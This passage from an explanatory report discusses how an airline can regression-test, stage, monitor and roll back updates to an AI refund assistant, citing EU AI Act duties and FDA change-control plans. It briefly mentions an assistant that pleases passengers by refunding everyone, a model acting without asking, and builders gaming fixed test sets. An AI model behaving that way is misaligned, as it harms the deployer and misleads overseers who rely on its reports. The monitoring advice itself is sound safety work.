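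Some of those 20 failures may be due to chance too. The airline can run the old version twice to see how many results change even when the model doesn't. If 18 cases go from pass to fail between those two runs, 20 failures are only weak evidence that the new version is worse.

The airline should also replace some of the test cases regularly, because builders learn to pass a fixed set. It should add a new case for each fault it discovers in use.

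After the regression test, the airline can release the new version to a small share of passengers. Suppose it has 1,000 conversations a day, and the update raises the rate of wrong answers about refunds from 1% to 3%. Staff can read about 100 conversations a day. The results after one week might be:

| Release | Conversations with the new version | Extra mistakes | Conversations read | Chance of raising an alarm |
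|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 7,000 | 140 | 700 | About 96% |
| 5% of passengers | 350 | 7 | 350 | About 82% |

The alarm goes off at 14 mistakes in 700 conversations for the larger release, or at eight in 350 for the smaller one. If the update hadn't changed the error rate, each threshold would be reached in fewer than 3% of weeks. The smaller release is somewhat less likely to expose the problem in a week, but it causes so many fewer mistakes that the airline can accept running it for another week.

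After the full release, staff can keep reading a random sample of conversations and watch for sudden changes in the number of refunds, complaints or cases handed to a person. These signals need to include mistakes that please passengers, because an assistant that refunds everyone would look successful if only satisfaction were tracked.

If something goes wrong, the airline can roll back to the last good version. To do that, it needs to have saved the instructions, documents and tool settings as well as the name of the model, since an old model with new instructions is another untested combination. Rollback doesn't recover money that the assistant has already refunded, or remove false notes that the bad version stored in its memory. Once GPT-5 is no longer available, the airline will have to fall back on another model that it has already tested, or on its own staff.

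### Who owes the evidence

The developer knows what it changed in the model, while the deployer knows the refund policy and can see what happened to passengers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration proposed in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) that each organisation in the chain should assure its own part. It compared this to finance, where a company relies on audited reports from its payroll processor and provides audited reports of its own.

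The EU AI Act of 2024 also separates the model from the finished system. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and tell the companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce large-scale risks.

The Act has further rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must test it, manage its risks and monitor it in use. The company that uses the system must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it and watch for problems. An airline that built its own system for screening applicants could have both sets of duties.

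Under the Act, a substantial modification can require a new assessment of a high-risk system. But if the system keeps learning after release, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A refund assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the delay hardly affects the airline.

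### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law allows a manufacturer to get some changes approved in advance. Normally, the manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But if its first application to sell the device includes a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA authorises that plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, although Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020.

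The plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA's 2024 guidance calls for acceptance criteria in advance and covers devices that update automatically. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts.

An airline could voluntarily write a similar plan for replacing its model:

- **The change:** a newer model from the same developer, with the same tools and refund policy.
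- **The test:** 1,000 regression cases and 600 new requests to change a payment card, with no refunds to a stranger's card and no category of complaint more than two points worse. The new version then serves 5% of passengers for two weeks.
- **The risks:** the new model may act without asking, so the booking software limits refunds to $500 during the trial.

Such a plan lets the airline test the argument for adaptability. The airline needs a process that rejects bad versions, but it doesn't have to predict how every future version will behave. To catch gradual decline, it should compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as well as with the previous one. If each version is allowed to be two points worse than the last, ten approved updates could make the assistant 20 points worse.

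US law uses an earlier baseline when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with one already on the market. If the existing device has changed under one of these plans, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that rents a general-purpose model may not know what the model's developer will change. The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that asks for comments but doesn't change the agency's policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering options for handling changes, from internal records to advance authorisation. It also asks how manufacturers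 should detect changes to another company's model.

Under the paper's approach, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device as people will use it, even if the model's developer had tested the model. Covington reports that developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, which manufacturers could cite with permission. That could save many manufacturers from obtaining the same information separately, but each would still need to test its own device.

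The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts it would. The agency has suggested this trade before, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when its design changes, while a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct design change. The trade seems reasonable for a tool whose mistakes a doctor will catch and can easily correct, but it would be much harder to justify if the first sign of a fault could be a patient's death.

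The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health centre, has described the goal as "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Later in October, US and UK regulators were still discussing how to develop suitable rules, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

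### What a deployer can do from outside

A deployer that can't inspect or control the model can still reduce the risk of an unexpected change:

- It can request a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, and record that version with every conversation. A name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month.
- It can check for retirement dates automatically. OpenAI lists them in a field that a customer's software can read.
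- It can run the same 50 requests every day. A sudden shift in the answers may reveal a change that the developer didn't announce, although 50 requests will miss many small ones.
- It can ask for notice of model updates in its contract, though a small customer may not have enough bargaining power to get it.
- It can keep its test cases, correct outcomes and past conversations in its own files, so that it doesn't lose them when a supplier closes a service.
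- It can test a second model in advance, preferably from another developer, in case the first becomes unavailable.

A small shop won't have time for all of this, but it should at least keep its own test cases and rerun the hardest ones before switching models. An airline should start testing replacements well before the old model is retired, because the first one it tries may fail.
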